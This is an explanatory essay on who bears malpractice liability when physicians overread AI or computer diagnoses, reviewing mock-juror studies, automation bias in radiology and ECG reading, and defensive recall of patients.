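Many physicians would object that they are liable for errors they can barely control. An overreader does not choose the software, cannot see how it works and often does not know the patient. The hospital decides how many ECGs she reads and whether she sees the computer's reading before forming her own. Even if she corrects most of the computer's errors, she may be liable for those she misses. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

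A physician can still cover the computer's printed interpretation, compare the leads, ask for an older ECG or refuse to sign a tracing she cannot read. The objection to holding her responsible is stronger when the evidence was ambiguous or the workload unsafe than when she signed without looking. Malpractice law partly reflects this, since it requires reasonable care rather than perfection. But courts usually judge a single reading already knowing the outcome, and a heavy workload is rarely a good defense for the physician who accepted it.

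One argument for holding the signer responsible is that patients need someone to sue. When federal law protects the manufacturer, the physician and her insurer may be the only source of compensation. A named person also has to explain what happened, while a company can avoid explaining by pointing to its label. If three parties blame one another, a patient with medical bills could wait years for an answer.

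Compensation does not have to depend on blaming a physician, though. Sweden insures patients against avoidable injuries, including some caused by a wrong diagnosis, and they can claim without proving that anyone was negligent. A separate authority handles discipline. Such insurance would give a hospital or manufacturer little reason to fix a recurring error unless the insurer charged them more for it.

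The other main argument is that liability makes readers careful. This is plausible, but the overreading cardiologists in Anh's study missed many false statements even though they worked in a country where patients sue readily. They might have done worse without that threat, but it did not make them as accurate as the cardiologists treating the patient. Fear of a lawsuit can also push a reader to accept the machine's answer when her own would be better. For example, a radiologist who recalls every woman with a CAD mark is harder to sue for a missed cancer, but she harms hundreds of healthy women.

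A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The physician would be responsible for reading the tracing or image with reasonable care, the hospital for her workload and for how it displays the software's output, and the manufacturer for the software's error rate and its own advertising claims. Existing law allows much of this, but patients can use it only if they find out where the error began. Hospitals could help by keeping the software's original reading alongside the signed one, with the time of each, so that an investigator can see who had which information when the doctor decided on treatment.

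## How jurors judge a reader whom the machine contradicted

In an American malpractice trial, the jury usually decides whether the physician used reasonable care. Jurors may judge her more harshly if a machine flagged what she missed than if she had worked alone. Court records contain little evidence either way, because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest take years. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have therefore tested this by asking members of the public to judge invented cases.

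### A missed bleed and a missed tumor

The group's first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, included 1,334 American adults: 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. As Cheng and Shroff (2025) explain in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, each participant answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

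The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned how often the AI was wrong or did not. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

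| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). In the cancer case, the same comparison showed an increase of 13.5 points. The 65.2 percent figure is for the cancer case without AI, although Cheng and Shroff's summary gives it for the version in which the AI also missed the cancer.

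An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave her no significant protection compared with the version without AI (p = 0.33 for the bleed and 0.77 for the cancer). When a radiologist misses something, an AI that contradicts her therefore hurts her defense more than one that agrees helps it.

Bernstein, quoted by Brown University, calls this effect an "AI penalty", but the jurors were not necessarily being unfair. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that even laypeople can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's earlier flag is better evidence that a careful reader could have seen the bleed than an expert's testimony at trial, because the expert already knows how the case ended. When the AI also missed the bleed, that was evidence that it was hard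 to see, but participants gave the radiologist little credit for that.

### What the error rates told jurors

When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient over the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, which was not significantly different from the share in the version without AI. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic and sympathize more with the radiologist once they know the AI makes mistakes.

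Participants must have expected a very accurate program, because if half of the stroke patients a program flags have a bleed, a radiologist should be extremely careful before dismissing a flag. CAD marks are false far more often, so a radiologist who dismissed one would have a better argument than the radiologist in the experiment, but the study did not test such a high rate of false alarms.

Bernstein's explanation fits the other error rate less well. Participants who learned that only 1 percent of the scans the AI cleared were abnormal had little reason to think it unreliable. They may have concluded that a bleed missed by such a good program must have been nearly invisible. But the figure also depends on how common bleeds are. If 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, a useless program that cleared every scan would be wrong in

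10 / 1,000 = 1 percent

of the scans it cleared. A lawyer could therefore use an impressive-sounding error rate to defend a radiologist even if the software was worthless.

For the missed cancer, the error rates lowered the share siding with the patient by only 7.1 and 5.6 percentage points. With about 136 people reading each version, differences that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen one illness as more severe than the other, but did not test this. Error rates may not help a radiologist persuade a jury in a missed-cancer case.

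### Reading before and after the AI's answer

The group's second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and doctors ordered a scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

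In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (75 percent) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53 percent) given the two-reading version. AJMC's article reverses this result in its second paragraph but gives the correct counts later.

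Participants sided against the radiologist more often after a single reading than after two, by 22 percentage points (uncertainty range roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes them as "almost 50% more likely" to do so, but the figure from the published counts is 41 percent. The 53 percent who sided against the radiologist after two readings is close to the 56.3 percent for the radiologist without AI in the first study. A second reading may therefore remove most of the added blame a radiologist faces when AI contradicts them, though the two studies used different groups of participants.

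AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. But the radiologist had overruled the machine, so deference is an odd explanation. A simpler explanation is that jurors blamed the radiologist for dismissing a warning after only one look. In the version with two readings, the radiologist both formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer and looked at the scan twice. A third version, with both readings after the AI's flag, would have shown whether jurors valued the independent opinion or just the second look.

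For mammography, the result favors radiologists who follow the CAD instructions and read the images before looking at the marks. An ECG overreader who starts with the computer's reading more closely resembles the radiologist who read only once. She could protect herself by covering the computer's reading and recording her own first. The record matters because a real jury would want proof of that first reading, whereas the study's participants were told it had happened.

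AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) quotes Bernstein as saying that each practice must weigh the lower legal risk against the longer reading time. A brief second reading may add little time. In the study of five radiologists described earlier, checking CAD marks added 23 seconds to each case.

### When following the advice causes the harm

In the Brown group's cases, the AI was either right or made the same mistake as the radiologist, and no radiologist accepted a false alarm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) came closer to that situation with a different kind of experiment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, they asked American adults to judge a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed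 the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, using answers that Americans gave in 2023. The table groups the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

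| Year and dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| 2020, nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 2023, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 2023, nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and harm, participants judged the physician more reasonable if the AI had recommended that dose. The difference was 1.22 points for either dose in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023. The later effect was only about a third as large, though the pattern was the same and Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as confirming the earlier ones. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

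Like potential jurors, German physicians preferred a physician who followed AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed 248 of them because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. On average, the respondents rated a physician who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose 6.03 and one who rejected it 5.31.

These findings seem to conflict with the Brown group's, in which an AI that agreed with the radiologist gave no significant protection, but the two could be compatible. Neither dosing study included a physician who worked without AI, so the gap between accepting and rejecting advice could come entirely from a penalty for rejecting it.

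### Why agreeing is the safer choice

A radiologist who thinks a spot flagged by AI on a mammogram is harmless may still have a legal reason to recall the patient. If she overrules the AI and misses a cancer, a jury may learn that the machine found it, while a patient recalled unnecessarily has extra tests but probably never sues. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, told Penn State that biases like this discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

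The radiologist Carl D'Orsi made a similar argument about CAD in *Part II*, a 2005 AuntMinnie interview about malpractice fears. He said a radiologist who wanted legal protection from CAD would have to act on every mark, which would greatly increase recalls. Her review would then add almost nothing, because it is useful only if she is willing to reject false marks.

The legal incentive should mainly produce false alarms rather than missed cancers. If a radiologist sees a suspicious mass that the software did not mark, recalling the patient is still the safer choice, and the lack of a mark would give the radiologist little protection for not doing so. A physician reading an ECG takes the greater legal risk by deleting a correct machine statement. The dosing studies suggest that jurors would be more forgiving if the physician accepted a wrong one.

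The change in verdicts gives a rough idea of how strong the incentive is. Suppose a radiologist recalls women whose chance of cancer is at least 2 percent, and cares only about avoiding lawsuits. If an AI flag raises her chance of losing a missed-cancer case from 65.2 to 78.7 percent, each missed cancer becomes about 1.21 times as costly to her. She would then recall women whose chance of cancer is at least

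2 / 1.21 = 1.7 percent.

That is a small change, although a flag on file could also encourage more patients to sue or raise the cost of a settlement.

Radiologists may respond more strongly than this because they overestimate their legal risk. Dick, Gallagher and colleagues surveyed radiologists who read mammograms in three American states. According to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*, in 2002 the radiologists put their chance of being sued within the next five years at 41 percent, but only 8 percent reported a claim in the previous five. In 2006 the figures were 35 and 10 percent.

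None of this means that radiologists would be legally safer without AI. Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on how often harm occurs as well as on how jurors judge it. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten bleeds, while with AI she misses six, three of which the AI had flagged. If every missed bleed led to a trial and a patient won as often as the mock jurors sided with one, she would lose 5.6 cases without AI and

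(3 × 0.729) + (3 × 0.50) = 3.7 cases

with it. Overruling the AI is riskier in a single case, but the AI could still reduce her total risk by preventing mistakes.

### Whether readers actually defer for legal safety

The most direct evidence comes from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They first read without AI and then with AI results that the researchers had invented, 12 of which were wrong. The researchers told them in one session that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved.

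The false alarms involved eight patients without cancer whom the supposed AI had labeled abnormal. Radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up in 51.4 percent of these readings without AI, 80.5 percent when they thought the AI results would not be saved, and 86.0 percent when they thought the results would be saved. The difference between the last two figures was statistically significant (p = 0.03) and is consistent with radiologists protecting themselves.

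The effect was small, however. The prospect of a permanent record accounted for 5.5 of the 34.6 percentage points by which false alarms rose, or about a sixth. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, which left five who each read eight X-rays, so 5.5 points is about two of 40 readings. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over a research case, so the effect might be larger in a clinic.

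When the AI wrongly called a patient with cancer normal, radiologists missed 33.0 percent of the cancers if they thought the result would stay on file and 26.7 percent if they did not. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Without AI they had missed 2.7 percent, so most of the increase in missed cancers occurred even when radiologists thought there would be no record. Automation bias explains that increase better than fear of a lawsuit does.

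Evidence from ordinary practice is weaker. In *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?*, Elmore, Taplin and colleagues (2005) compared radiologists' views on malpractice with their actual recall rates. Of the 124 radiologists who answered the survey, 76 percent were concerned about the effect of lawsuits on mammography, and 58.5 percent said their concern had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended, according to *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*. Yet the researchers found no direct association between these concerns and recall rates. D'Orsi, a member of the team, thought that nearly all the radiologists were reading defensively, which would leave no group of non-defensive readers for comparison. That is possible, but the result would be the same if fear of lawsuits had no effect.

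Radiologists rejected nearly all of CAD's marks, so they did not defer to it. But most clinics discarded the marks, which put CAD users in a situation closer to that of the radiologists who thought the AI results would not be saved. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions now keep AI findings permanently with the images. A hospital that starts saving marks could test the incentive by comparing how often its radiologists reject false ones before and after the change.

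*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found that most physicians said they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if they disagreed with an AI. They were describing their intentions, though, and Tsai's residents followed wrong computer ECG statements far more often than expected from their unaided readings. On the evidence so far, fear of legal liability probably adds somewhat to false alarms, but automation bias is the larger and better-established problem.

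### From a short story to a verdict

Mock jurors read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and then deliberate. Deliberation could make the differences larger. If a jury of twelve adopted whatever view at least seven members held at the start, the patient would win about 94 percent of cases when each juror had a 75 percent chance of siding with her, but only 47 percent when each had a 53 percent chance. A 22-point difference in individual jurors' chances of siding with her would thus grow to 47 points in verdicts. Expert testimony could make the differences smaller, for example if an expert explained why a careful radiologist would dismiss the alarm.

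The Brown group's participants decided only whether the radiologist had breached the duty of care, not whether the breach caused the injury, so these percentages are not estimates of how often patients would win. The results could still affect settlements, because lawyers negotiate them partly by estimating what a jury would do.

Neither study used an ECG or a mammogram. An AI's conclusion that a brain scan is abnormal is more like a printed ECG diagnosis than a CAD mark, but no experiment here asked jurors to judge a cardiologist who signed a report without removing the computer's false diagnosis of "atrial fibrillation".

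*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Actual claims like these may soon provide better evidence, but English judges normally decide such cases without a jury, so the NHS claims would not show how American jurors respond.
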